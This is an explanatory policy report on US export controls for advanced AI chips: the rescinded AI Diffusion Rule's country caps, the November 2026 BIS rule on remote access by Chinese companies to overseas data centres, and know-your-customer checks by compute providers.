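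Aolani could instead have sought national approval. Each approved company's ceiling in the first quarter of 2026 was 1.9 billion TPP, which was enough for the cluster. But Aolani would have had to name ByteDance as a customer before getting any chips, and it would have needed permission to let ByteDance train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. The cluster was large enough for a training run of that size.

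INF Tech's arrangement in Indonesia would have fitted more easily within the rule's limits. Indosat bought 2,300 Blackwell chips, which total about 83 million TPP if each has the B200's rating. That is three times the small-order allowance, so Indosat would have needed a licence, but the purchase would have used only about a tenth of Indonesia's cap.

### What the rule did about Chinese customers

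In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS restricted rentals of computing power only for training models covered by the new control on model weights (ECCN 4E091). It did not require a licence for remote access or forbid Chinese companies from renting.

Without authorisation from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), approved companies could not "train an AI model specified in ECCN 4E091" at a site outside the allied tier, or rent out infrastructure to train one "for an entity headquartered outside of" that tier. The ban applied equally to Chinese, Indian and Malaysian customers. BIS allowed approved companies to rent out chips for inference, which "would only become prohibited if equivalent restrictions are put in place" for computers inside the United States.

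To get their exemption, companies in the allied tier had to make a similar certification that they would not use the chips to give customers from outside the tier remote access "for training AI models specified in ECCN 4E091". In its introduction to the rule, however, BIS described the certificate as ruling out access "sufficient to train" such a model. Under that description, a Japanese provider would have violated its certification by renting ByteDance a very large cluster for any purpose, whereas the certificate's own wording covered only the training itself. The narrower reading is better because companies would have signed the certificate, but the discrepancy may help explain why summaries of the rule differ on how far it restricted cloud services.

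BIS also added a warning sign to its guidance for exporters. A provider that helped a customer from outside the allied tier train one of these models "should inquire if the customer intends to export the model". If the customer did, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply. This advice was meant to help providers avoid complicity in an illegal export of the weights, and a provider that made the inquiry could still rent out the chips.

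These clauses left many uses unrestricted. A Chinese company could have rented 16,000 H100s from an approved provider and trained a commercial model the size of the largest Llama 3.1, because training it takes fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold would also have risen over time. BIS exempted models with published weights, and private models no more capable than the best published one, so each stronger open model would have exempted more private ones. The certificate and the conditions for approved companies did not apply to chips bought in small orders, so a Malaysian company could have bought 1,700 H100s a year and rented all of them to a single firm in Shanghai.

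The caps would have limited Chinese rentals mainly by leaving fewer chips to rent in middle-tier countries, which would also have reduced the supply for everyone else there.

### The case for the caps

Before the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS treated even a small shipment of chips to a dangerous destination as a risk. The rule extended this concern to large numbers of chips in countries it did not consider dangerous, because a country with enough chips can host the training of a frontier model. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* says one aim was to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS spoke of building a "trusted technology ecosystem".

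The caps were also a bargaining tool. BIS expected them to encourage entities "to meet the conditions to qualify" for approved status, and it offered to double the allocation of governments that gave assurances. A provider in Johor that can buy as many chips as it likes has little commercial reason to screen its staff against US lists or give BIS the names of its customers. But it might do both to avoid a cap of 50,000 H100s for the whole country. That incentive works only if the provider cannot get comparable chips elsewhere.

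Steptoe notes that some AI companies publicly supported the rule, while several prominent American AI and technology firms criticised it.

### The industry's objections

Nvidia was the rule's best-known opponent, according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of US chip industry revenue, made the most detailed criticism. In comments filed that April, it complained that BIS had written the rule without formally consulting the industry and doubted that BIS had the staff to enforce it.

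The association's simplest objection was that every middle-tier country got the same cap, whatever its size. It gave the example of India and Luxembourg, where 50,000 H100s is one chip for every 28,000 people and one for every 13, respectively. BIS did not explain this choice. A uniform cap makes sense only if the aim was to keep any one country below the scale of frontier training. Population would then be irrelevant, but so would much of the economic need that BIS said it wanted to meet.

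The association also predicted a rush for licences. One large cloud company could use up a country's whole allocation, and buyers would apply early and for more than they needed to keep competitors out. BIS had tried to prevent this by demanding purchase orders and limiting most licences to a year. But it accepted orders that were conditional on getting the licence, so a speculative order would have cost the buyer little. Worldwide approval would have further favoured the biggest cloud companies, since smaller American rivals would have struggled to meet the conditions.

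Some of the other complaints are weaker. The Semiconductor Industry Association wrote that more than twenty NATO allies were in the middle tier. The number is 19, based on a comparison of the allied list with NATO's 32 members, though it is still strange to treat Poland or Portugal this way. The association also warned that a country with chip-packaging plants would exhaust its cap as unfinished chips passed through, because BIS would count the same computing power at each stage. BIS had exempted most private manufacturing from the caps, so this would have affected only shipments outside the exemption, such as chips sent for repair.

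The association's argument about the pace of technology was stronger. The TPP of some members' products had risen almost fourfold in two years. The small-order allowance was a fixed amount of TPP, so a buyer who could get 1,700 H100s could get only about 750 B200s, and fewer still of any later chip. BIS planned to review the country allocations every year but set no similar schedule for the small-order allowance.

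US partners and allies protested against the rule, as did industry, according to Morrison Foerster. The Trump administration adopted much of this criticism. Jenner & Block reports that BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". According to Kharon, BIS also said that the rule had harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

### Would the caps have driven countries to Chinese chips?

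The most far-reaching objection was that customers who could not get enough American chips would buy Chinese ones. If so, the caps would have reduced American companies' sales without limiting anyone's computing power, and the US government would have had little to bargain with.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's evidence was that Alibaba Cloud had expanded its range of AI models for foreign customers in January 2025, and that Huawei had opened a data centre in Egypt and released an Arabic language model the year before. These examples show Chinese companies selling cloud services abroad, but they do not show that China could supply advanced chips in the quantities that the caps would have denied to other countries.

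Production figures suggest that China could not have replaced Nvidia as the supplier to the capped countries. Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's, and exporting all 904,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's estimate would have matched the basic caps of 18 middle-tier countries and left Chinese companies with none. China has no such surplus, since its AI companies need to rent Nvidia chips abroad.

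The quality of Chinese chips would also have discouraged foreign buyers from switching to them for training. Even Chinese AI companies seldom pre-train large models on domestic chips, and a foreign buyer would have had less help with Huawei's software than a company in Shenzhen. The case is less clear for inference, because a government that wanted a modest national AI service could have used Chinese chips. But a project that small might also have fitted within the allowance for small orders, in which case the caps would have given it little reason to switch.

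Two versions of the objection remain plausible despite these figures. First, Beijing could choose to supply a few prominent foreign projects at a loss. A site equivalent to 50,000 H100s would take less than 6% of the Chinese-made stock, which Beijing could spare for a diplomatic success. Second, the association feared that customers would eventually "design out American technologies" once they saw the United States as an unreliable supplier. Caps lasting to 2027 would probably have caused little switching, because customers had few alternatives. Caps lasting ten years might have caused a great deal, particularly if Huawei's output grew quickly. As the rule never took effect, nobody can measure how customers would have responded.

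Chinese companies renting Nvidia capacity in Southeast Asia would have had the strongest reason to use more Huawei chips. Losing that capacity would have sent them back to domestic suppliers, whatever Malaysia or the Gulf states decided to buy.

### Eighteen months without a replacement

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told staff not to enforce it in the meantime. BIS promised a formal notice and "a much simpler rule" (quoted by Jenner & Block). The law firm O'Melveny expected negotiations with individual countries to replace the uniform caps. Kirkland & Ellis (2025) warned that it was unclear when a replacement would come or whether it would be stricter than the rules in force before January.

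The same day, BIS issued a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. According to Reed Smith, the statement relied on existing end-use controls, which still did not cover ordinary commercial training for a Chinese tenant.

No replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule appeared for eighteen months. The rule, including its worldwide licence requirement, stayed in the regulations, and exporters who shipped chips to Malaysia without a licence were relying on an official's instruction not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster says companies could not tell which parts of the rule were still valid, because some parts had written older BIS guidance into law. During 2026 the administration turned to chip rentals, and The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported that officials were drafting a rule on them.

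In that rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. It removed the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights and several of the accompanying exemptions. It kept the exemption for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the *foreign direct product rule*, which brings chips made abroad with US technology under the EAR. Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan, so BIS relies on this provision to regulate a shipment from there to Johor.

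Licence requirements returned for the countries that had needed licences before 2025, and BIS added five more, including Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia. No country now has a cap. BIS still puts pressure on individual countries, warning that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the US export control system.

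## The US remote-access rule of November 2026

With the country caps gone, BIS controls foreign data centres through two licence requirements. One applies everywhere outside the United States and depends on how much computing power a data centre provides to companies from China and other embargoed countries. The other covers shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American.

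### From warnings to a rule

In its policy statement of 13 May 2025, BIS told exporters and cloud providers that its existing controls on weapons and military-intelligence work could apply to the training of AI models. A company shipping chips to a Malaysian data centre could need a licence if it knew that the data centre would train models for a company based in a D:5 country or Macau, and that the models would support weapons or military-intelligence work. Knowing only who the customer was did not trigger the requirement, so a provider could still train a shopping assistant for a firm in Hangzhou without a licence.

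A year later, on 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance to clear up confusion it had caused. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies into its worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters asked whether they could sell freely to, for example, the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. BIS said in the guidance that the older requirement still applied. It also told "bona fide operators of data centers" that they could keep using and servicing chips they already had "until further notice". Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* calls this a limited, temporary reprieve. It also notes that BIS pointed exporters to its procedure for reporting their own violations, which may mean that BIS expected them to review past sales. The guidance did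 not affect Chinese companies that rented chips from a Malaysian owner.

On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed Lawler's Remote Access Security Act. According to Latham & Watkins, the bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access, through the internet or a cloud service, to items under the EAR. BIS would decide how to use that power. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, told companies to expect closer scrutiny of cloud contracts with foreign users and to prepare better records of each transaction. There is a Senate version, S. 3519, but only the House had passed the bill when BIS published its own rule in November.

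The rule came out a week after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud provider suspected of diversion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly said the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, ABC News reported. The BIS press release (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This may matter because BIS staff will have to answer exporters' questions about a text that other departments drafted.

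### How a rental comes to need a licence

Because BIS regulates rentals through the hardware, the licence requirement arises when someone exports the chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. Under the EAR, a "transfer (in-country)" includes a change in what an item is used for, even if the item does not move. A data centre in Johor that bought its chips to serve Malaysian banks and then signs up a large Chinese tenant has changed their use, and BIS can require a licence for that change. BIS could therefore regulate rentals without waiting for the Remote Access Security Act.

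Suppose the Malaysian-owned company in Johor has 1,000 H100s and wants to rent all of them to a firm in Shanghai for ordinary commercial training. Before November 2026 it needed no licence. Whether it needs one now depends on the chips, what the company knows, the customer, the amount of computing power and the purpose.

According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies to advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory, which BIS controls separately. A foreign-made product normally falls outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up a small enough share of its value, usually 25% or less. BIS does not apply that exemption here, so the requirement covers a server assembled in Malaysia around eight Nvidia chips, however much of the rest is local.

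The exporter or provider must also have "knowledge" of the forbidden use. BIS can infer it from evidence that a person consciously disregarded facts or avoided learning them. For an exporter, what counts is knowledge at the time of the transaction. Nvidia knew of ByteDance's planned cluster with Aolani Cloud and raised no objection, so under the new rule it could not have shipped those chips without a licence. An exporter that made proper enquiries and was deceived by a shell company is in a much better position. BIS therefore expects data centres, chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including on direct or indirect ownership by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. (How providers go about this is the subject of the next section.)

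The rule applies the same test to a cloud customer as to a buyer of chips, based on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Hong Kong counts as China. A start-up whose founders moved its real headquarters from Shenzhen to Singapore falls outside the wording, even if most of its engineers are still in Shenzhen. BIS's demand that providers look into Chinese ownership and control goes further than this test. The provider should discover whether an investor from China holds a minority stake, but such a stake does not by itself make the customer a Chinese company.

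The rule also covers data centres that provide "direct or indirect access" to computing power "to or for" such a company, so going through a reseller does not avoid it. Tencent's contract for chips near Osaka, made through a third party, would be covered if Datasection, the owner, knew who was behind the contract. Selling the data centre does not avoid the rule either, because the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence for a later change of use even if the current owner took no part in the original export.

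BIS exempts what it calls commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. It reasons that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption depends on how the chips are used, so it does not cover everything a company does. Without a licence, ByteDance could rent chips abroad to choose videos for TikTok, but it would need one to train its Doubao language models on the same machines. A provider that cannot see what its tenant is running has to trust what the tenant says or find a technical way to check it.

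The exemption does not help the company in Johor, because the firm in Shanghai wants to train language models. The remaining question is the amount.

### The threshold in chips

BIS sets the threshold at an aggregate TPP of 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so 758 of them total 11.99 million and one more exceeds the threshold. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so up to 333 stay below it. In ordinary eight-chip servers, the maximum is 94 servers with H100s or 41 with B200s. The 1,000 H100s in Johor have an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million, so the company needs a licence.

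| Cluster | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s, or 333 B200s | 11.99 million | just under 1 |
| 2,048 H800s, on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model | 32 million | 2.7 |
| INF Tech in Indonesia, about 2,300 Blackwell chips | 83 million | 7 |
| ByteDance's possible cluster in Indonesia, 7,000 B200s | 252 million | 21 |
| ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion | 108 |

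(The figure for INF Tech assumes that each chip has the B200's rating. Blackwell chips in Nvidia's 72-chip racks are rated slightly higher, which would make the multiple nearer 8.)

BIS has set a low threshold, about a seventh of the size of INF Tech's cluster, which itself appeared too small to train today's largest models in a useful time. TPP is speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, so a cluster at the threshold of 12 million TPP can do at most 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, whatever type of chip it uses. Such a cluster would take at least 19 months to train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which required 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

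But a cluster below the threshold is not necessarily harmless. DeepSeek reported that the main training of V3, which drew worldwide attention when it was released in December 2024, took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with the same calculation speed but slower connections. The same run would take about five months on 758 of these chips. So two years after V3, a patient and very efficient company could still train a model of that class abroad without anyone applying for a licence, though it could not keep up with the leading laboratories this way.

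A second reason for a low limit is that it makes it harder to avoid needing a licence by splitting up the chips. A company that wanted ByteDance's 36,000 B200s without a licence would have to spread them over 109 separate data centres. If the limit were ten times as high, it would need only 11.

Aggregate TPP measures how fast a group of chips can calculate, regardless of how long they are used. A data centre that rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company for one afternoon therefore exceeds the threshold, while one that rents it 700 for five years does not, even though it supplies about 31 million chip-hours, eleven times what DeepSeek reported for V3. Measuring speed is reasonable if the aim is to prevent large training runs, which need many chips at once. It does much less to limit an AI company's other uses of chips, such as answering users' requests or running hundreds of small experiments.

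### Whose chips are added together

BIS's explanation of the rule leaves unclear whether the threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together, which matters a lot to a large cloud company. In one place it describes a data centre that provides significant computing power to "an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and in another it refers to "companies". Law firms' summaries differ in the same way. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to more than 12 million aggregate TPP going to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies" and "customers".

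If the limit applies to each customer, a data centre in Singapore could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies, 7,000 chips in all, without a licence. If BIS adds all Chinese customers together, the same data centre would need a licence after the first 758 chips, and a big provider could exceed the limit by renting one chip each to 759 small Chinese customers.

Two things favour adding together the computing power that a site supplies to all its D:5 and Macau customers. BIS describes its target as the data centre that supplies a significant volume, which suggests a total for the site. Morrison Foerster also advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves D:5 and Macau customers, as a group, from the power that serves everyone else, which makes most sense if the group's total counts. A careful provider will probably use this stricter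 reading until BIS says otherwise. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies send BIS comments on both the threshold and the method of adding up.

Chips in different buildings count together if the data centres are "linked", meaning networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator that rents 500 H100s to Chinese companies at each of three linked sites has an aggregate TPP of 24 million and needs a licence. If it ran the sites independently, each would have a TPP of 8 million and it would not need a licence. The Chinese tenants would have as many chips as before, but they could no longer easily use them all for one job.

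This method does not add up what one customer rents from different providers. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten providers in ten countries, giving it 7,000 chips with an aggregate TPP of 111 million, more than nine times the threshold. No provider would need a licence, since each would be under the limit and would have no reason to know about the other nine. BIS could add up such rentals only if providers also reported their smaller Chinese customers.

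How much this matters depends on what the company wants to do. Training one large model across ten sites is hard, because the internet between them is thousands of times slower than the network inside one. Inference and fine-tuning are easy to divide among sites, and so is the production of artificial training data, in which finished models write text for new ones to learn from. BIS says it wants to prevent the "training or running" of advanced models, but a count for each site is much better suited to preventing training.

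### Data centres that already had Chinese tenants

Providers that were already over the threshold when BIS published the rule must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026. A pending application is not enough. Providers that carry on without a licence after the deadline "face future export restrictions". Some shipments that were already on their way have a 30-day grace period.

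The sanction is unusual. A provider that takes on a large new Chinese tenant without a licence breaks the rules at once, but for an existing tenant the threat is that the provider will not get more American chips. This will worry Indosat or Datasection, whose business depends on buying the next generation. It should worry a provider much less if it has all the chips it wants and a tenant signed for five to seven years. Such a provider could serve out the lease, although it would risk losing Nvidia's spare parts and support.

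BIS will consider licence applications case by case, a more lenient standard than the one for selling the same hardware. In the January 2026 policy that opened case-by-case review for the H200, BIS (2026) kept a presumption of denial for more powerful chips. A Chinese company that wants to buy B200s can therefore expect a refusal, while a provider that wants to rent B200s in Johor to that company has some chance of getting a licence. BIS has not fully closed the gap between buying and renting, and how far it does will depend on the licences it grants.

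BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Providers have to be licensed four weeks later, so most will need to apply under the current wording, before BIS can respond to their objections.

Lawyers also worry about liability for past deployments. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS has made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre deployments that gave D:5 and Macau companies remote access. A provider like Aolani or Datasection would at worst lose future chip supplies if its old contracts were lawful. If they were not, it and the companies that sold it the chips could be penalised for what they have already done.

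The providers seem to have the stronger argument on ordinary rentals. The BIS letters of 2009 and 2014 support their position, and Wiley says outright that US export controls did not bar data centres from giving such access before November 2026. In May 2025 BIS treated training for Chinese companies as a problem only when it served weapons or military intelligence. If renting had already been illegal, the new licence requirement and its 90 days would have been largely unnecessary.

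BIS would have a stronger case where a rental was really a purchase, for example if a Chinese company chose the hardware, paid for it in advance and leased the entire cluster for most of its useful life. A regulator could argue that this company was the true recipient of the chips, so the sale had needed a licence since November 2023. Applying this argument to ByteDance's cluster with Aolani would depend on who was paying for the expansion, which nobody has said publicly. The reprieve of May 2026 would not be a complete defence, because BIS offered it only to genuine operators whose other activities were consistent with the EAR.

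### Licences for five countries

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil are on BIS's list because it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any of these countries, or to transfer chips between owners within them. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The licence requirement applies regardless of the 12 million threshold. A supplier selling a hundred H100s to a Malaysian university for its own researchers needs a licence, even if the university has no Chinese customers.

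The exemption for American companies depends on reports from the exporter, which are monthly according to Stan. The reports give BIS a regular record of where American cloud companies are putting their chips in these countries. The companies can keep building while their local competitors wait for licences, which gives an American provider in Johor a clear advantage over a Malaysian one.

The exemption does not cover the rule on Chinese tenants. Oracle still needs a licence to serve ByteDance from Johor with more than 758 H100s. The two requirements combine as follows for several kinds of data centre.

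| Data centre and customers | Licence to bring in new chips because of the country? | Licence because of the customers? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian provider in Johor, Malaysian customers only | Yes | No |
| Malaysian provider in Johor, 1,000 H100s for a Shanghai firm | Yes | Yes |
| Oracle in Johor, large cluster for ByteDance | No, with reports | Yes |
| Datasection in Japan, large cluster for Tencent | No | Yes |
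| Provider in Japan, 700 H100s in all for Chinese companies | No | No |
| American provider in Virginia, large cluster for ByteDance | No | No |

BIS has also made it harder for chip designers in countries now subject to licensing to get their own advanced chips made. Factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are export-controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise, and BIS has removed some of the ways they could do so. Without that change, a Chinese-backed designer in Singapore might have had a foreign factory make the kind of chips it could no longer buy from Nvidia.

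Host governments are also under pressure. BIS has threatened to penalise countries that tolerate evasion, without defining what that means. Singapore, whose police are investigating Megaspeed, would presumably pass any test, but a government with no law against renting computers to Chinese companies may not know what it is supposed to enforce. BIS can also act against individual companies by temporarily banning exports to them or by putting them on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties to whom nobody may export American goods without a licence.

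### Data centres on American soil

The last row of the second table shows the strangest result of the rule. ByteDance would need its provider to get a licence for a cluster in Johor, but could rent the same cluster in Virginia without one. Selling a chip to a company in Virginia for use there is not an export, and the EAR defines a transfer as a change of use or user within the same *foreign* country, so a new tenant in an American data centre involves neither an export nor a transfer. ByteDance has rented Nvidia's best chips from Oracle inside the United States before.

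If rented computing power can help China develop weapons or plan cyber-attacks, the reasons BIS gives for the rule also apply to data centres in the United States. Tang and Tran write that the Remote Access Security Act aims to bring some foreign access to computers in the United States under export control. If the Senate passed it, BIS could apply its threshold to American data centres too, without having to depend on the movement of a chip.

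The present arrangement can still be defended, because American officials have far more power over a provider in Virginia than over one in Johor. If the rule pushes Chinese tenants out of Southeast Asia and some of them move to American data centres, the government will see more of what they do. But the smaller and more secretive tenants, at least, seem unlikely to move there, since they may want to avoid American surveillance. They might also expect Congress to bar them from American data centres before a five-year lease ended.

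### The arguments over restricting rentals

The main argument for the rule is consistency. The United States has forbidden the sale of its best chips to China to limit what Chinese companies can train, and the ban makes little sense while the same companies use those chips remotely. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and Tang and Tran describe remote access as a "path of least resistance" around the ban on shipments. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the rule an important step in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), and said that America's most advanced AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That is true of the Blackwell chips, but the administration has allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to approved Chinese buyers since the winter,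 which weakens the consistency argument.

If ChinaTalk's estimate is about right, chips used remotely were the largest source of computing power for Chinese companies. Most of that power was in a few very large clusters, all far above 12 million TPP, so the rule is aimed at the right target. Nobody yet knows how much of this remote use BIS will license.

Some opponents think that the United States learns more by letting Chinese companies rent American chips, and that driving them back to domestic chips would make them harder to watch. This argument is more convincing for American providers than for one like Aolani. In Southeast Asia, the licence procedure should improve what BIS knows, because a provider that applies has to say who its customer is. BIS would lose information about tenants who return to domestic chips or split their rentals into pieces below the threshold.

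Others object that dependence on rented chips gives Washington leverage that it can use only once. It could cut off a Chinese company that trains all its models in Johor at a time of its choosing, such as during a crisis over Taiwan, but the company would then invest in Huawei's chips and the threat would be gone. The argument has some force, but the leverage also shrinks while Washington waits. Tenants keep the models they have finished, so each year of open access reduces what a later cut-off could achieve, and Huawei's output is growing whether or not anyone cuts off the rentals. Case-by-case licensing can also preserve the leverage, because BIS could license some clusters for short periods and decline to renew the licences if relations worsened. It would lose the leverage mainly by refusing every application.

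China's possible retaliation is the most serious of the objections, because there is a recent precedent. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the magnets in cars, missiles and factory machinery. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which affected thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. Ten days later Beijing announced broad new controls on rare earth exports. At the end of October the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year. The 2025 rule, much like the one of November 2026, extended a control to Chinese business activity it had not previously covered, and BIS had to back down within weeks.

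American officials are plainly aware of the risk of Chinese retaliation. ABC News reported that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. BIS released the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping, and while the trade truce was still fragile. The remote-access rule affects far fewer companies than the ownership rule did, but they include ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. If Beijing did respond by restricting rare earth exports, the administration could give way by approving licences, without repealing the rule.

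There is also a commercial case against restrictions. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* accepts that the Remote Access Security Act would probably make it harder for adversaries to develop military equipment and AI, but expects it to limit innovation in the United States as well. That act could reach American data centres. The November rule spares them, so its costs fall on Nvidia, which loses sales in Southeast Asia, and on providers outside the United States. BIS says in its press release that it is committed to spreading American technology around the world for legitimate commercial purposes. That commitment is hard to reconcile with requiring a licence for every Malaysian or Brazilian company that wants to buy the technology, particularly when the buyer has no Chinese customers.

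## How providers check who their customers are

The remote-access rule depends on facts that a provider cannot learn from its servers, such as which company controls a tenant, where that company has its headquarters and what it wants the chips for. Providers find these out through *know-your-customer checks* (KYC), which banks developed to keep out money launderers. BIS now expects data centres everywhere to make these checks. A provider that chose not to ask has a weak defence if it claims ignorance, and Reed Smith reported that in 2025 BIS warned companies against "self-blinding".

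### One application from start to finish

Suppose a Singapore company unknown in Johor asks the Malaysian-owned provider there to rent it 1,000 H100s for two years. At two dollars per chip-hour, the contract is worth about $35 million. If the customer counts as Chinese, the rental exceeds the rule's threshold and the provider needs a licence. A careful provider would make the following checks, drawn from BIS guidance, lawyers' advice and banking practice.

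| Check | Evidence | Who holds it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Company register entry, address, signatory's identity papers | Public register, applicant | Open no account |
| Beneficial owners | Share register, declaration of who controls the company | Applicant | Ask for certified copies, then decline |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Group chart, consolidated accounts, stock exchange filings | Parent company and its auditors | Treat the customer as Chinese: stay under the threshold or apply for a licence |
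| Restricted lists | US lists of sanctioned and restricted parties | US government, which publishes them | Settle any near match before signing |
| Stated use | Project description, signed promise about end use | Applicant | Ask for detail, then consult BIS |
| Resale | Contract clause, names of the final users | Reseller | Forbid resale or limit the number of chips |
| Conduct during the contract | Access logs, payments, notice of new owners | Provider, except for ownership | Suspend the service |

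The company register lists the applicant's date of incorporation as well as its name. In May 2025, BIS told chip exporters to check that date and the applicant's ownership, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted industry guidance on preventing diversion*. A company founded six weeks before it asks for $35 million of computing power should be able to explain where the money comes from. A residential address is another warning sign.

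Ownership is harder to establish. A *beneficial owner* is a person who ultimately owns or controls a company, whoever holds the shares on paper. Under US banking rules, this means anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it. If the Singapore applicant has five shareholders with 20% each, the form might name only the managing director, even if three of the shareholders are investors from Shenzhen who together hold 60%. BIS expects providers to look into any direct or indirect ownership from China, so the provider should ask for the whole share register. Singapore requires companies to record who controls them, but only the authorities can search the central register of this information, so the provider has to rely largely on what the applicant submits.

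The licence requirement depends on where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. If a Cayman Islands company owns 60% of the applicant and a Shenzhen company owns all of the Cayman one, the ultimate parent is in Shenzhen and the provider needs a licence. Consolidated accounts are good evidence of who the parent is, because a parent has to include the subsidiaries it controls. A listed parent publishes these accounts, but a private one can withhold them, and the provider then has to decide how much to trust the applicant's own ownership chart.

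Screening against the US lists is cheap, and software does most of it. But a Chinese company can have one name in characters and several in English, so the software flags many harmless firms, and someone has to compare addresses and directors to clear them. A clean result also proves little under the remote-access rule, because the rule covers every company headquartered in China and most of them are not on any list.

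Providers depend on applicants to say what they plan to compute, but they can check whether the stated use is plausible. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* recommends looking more closely at customers that cannot explain their end use or lack the business history and technical skill to use advanced chips. A retailer that wants a customer-service chatbot has no obvious need for 1,000 linked H100s. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, so a Chinese tenant has a reason to describe its work as one.

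If the Singapore company turns out to be a reseller, the provider has identified the reseller but not the customers using the chips. It can require the reseller to run the same checks and hand over its customers' names. Resellers have a commercial reason to refuse, because the provider could then sell to those customers directly. A provider that gets no names could limit the reseller to fewer than 758 H100s, though the limit would have to be lower if the provider has other Chinese tenants and BIS counts all their chips together.

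Once the contract begins, the provider holds better evidence than it did before. Its logs record who connected, when and from where, and Morrison Foerster points out that investigators may later want them. Its bank statements show who pays. A transfer from a company in Hangzhou that nobody mentioned in the application would be worth a telephone call. Ownership can change too. If a Chinese company buys the applicant in the eighth month, the data centre is supplying a Chinese customer from then on, and a rental that needed no licence in January needs one in September. The contract should therefore oblige the customer to report new owners and allow the provider to suspend the service, or the provider could be in breach when it cuts the tenant off. (Measuring what the chips actually compute is a separate, technical problem.)

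Some doubts will remain after these checks. Under BIS's standard practice, described in a rule for chip factories (BIS 2025), a company that sees a red flag must investigate it. If the answers do not settle the matter, the company should ask for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence. The Johor provider may find it simpler to turn the customer away.

### From a research proposal to a legal duty

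The US government first considered identity checks for cloud customers because hackers abroad were renting American servers to attack American targets. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers.

Egan and Heim (2023) applied the idea to AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to require KYC from companies that rent out very large amounts of computing power, mainly to give officials early warning of dangerous advances in AI. Closing the gap in export controls was a second benefit. They argued that controlling access is more precise than controlling chip sales, because a government can set the amount of computing power and withdraw access at any time. The threshold for checks would have changed as the technology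 advanced, so that ordinary customers would not be checked.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) widened the proposal to give compute providers four jobs: securing AI systems against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do and cutting off those who break the rules. They also argued that providers already have most of the information they need. A customer's chip count, hours and pattern of use can indicate whether it is training a large model, without anyone reading its data.

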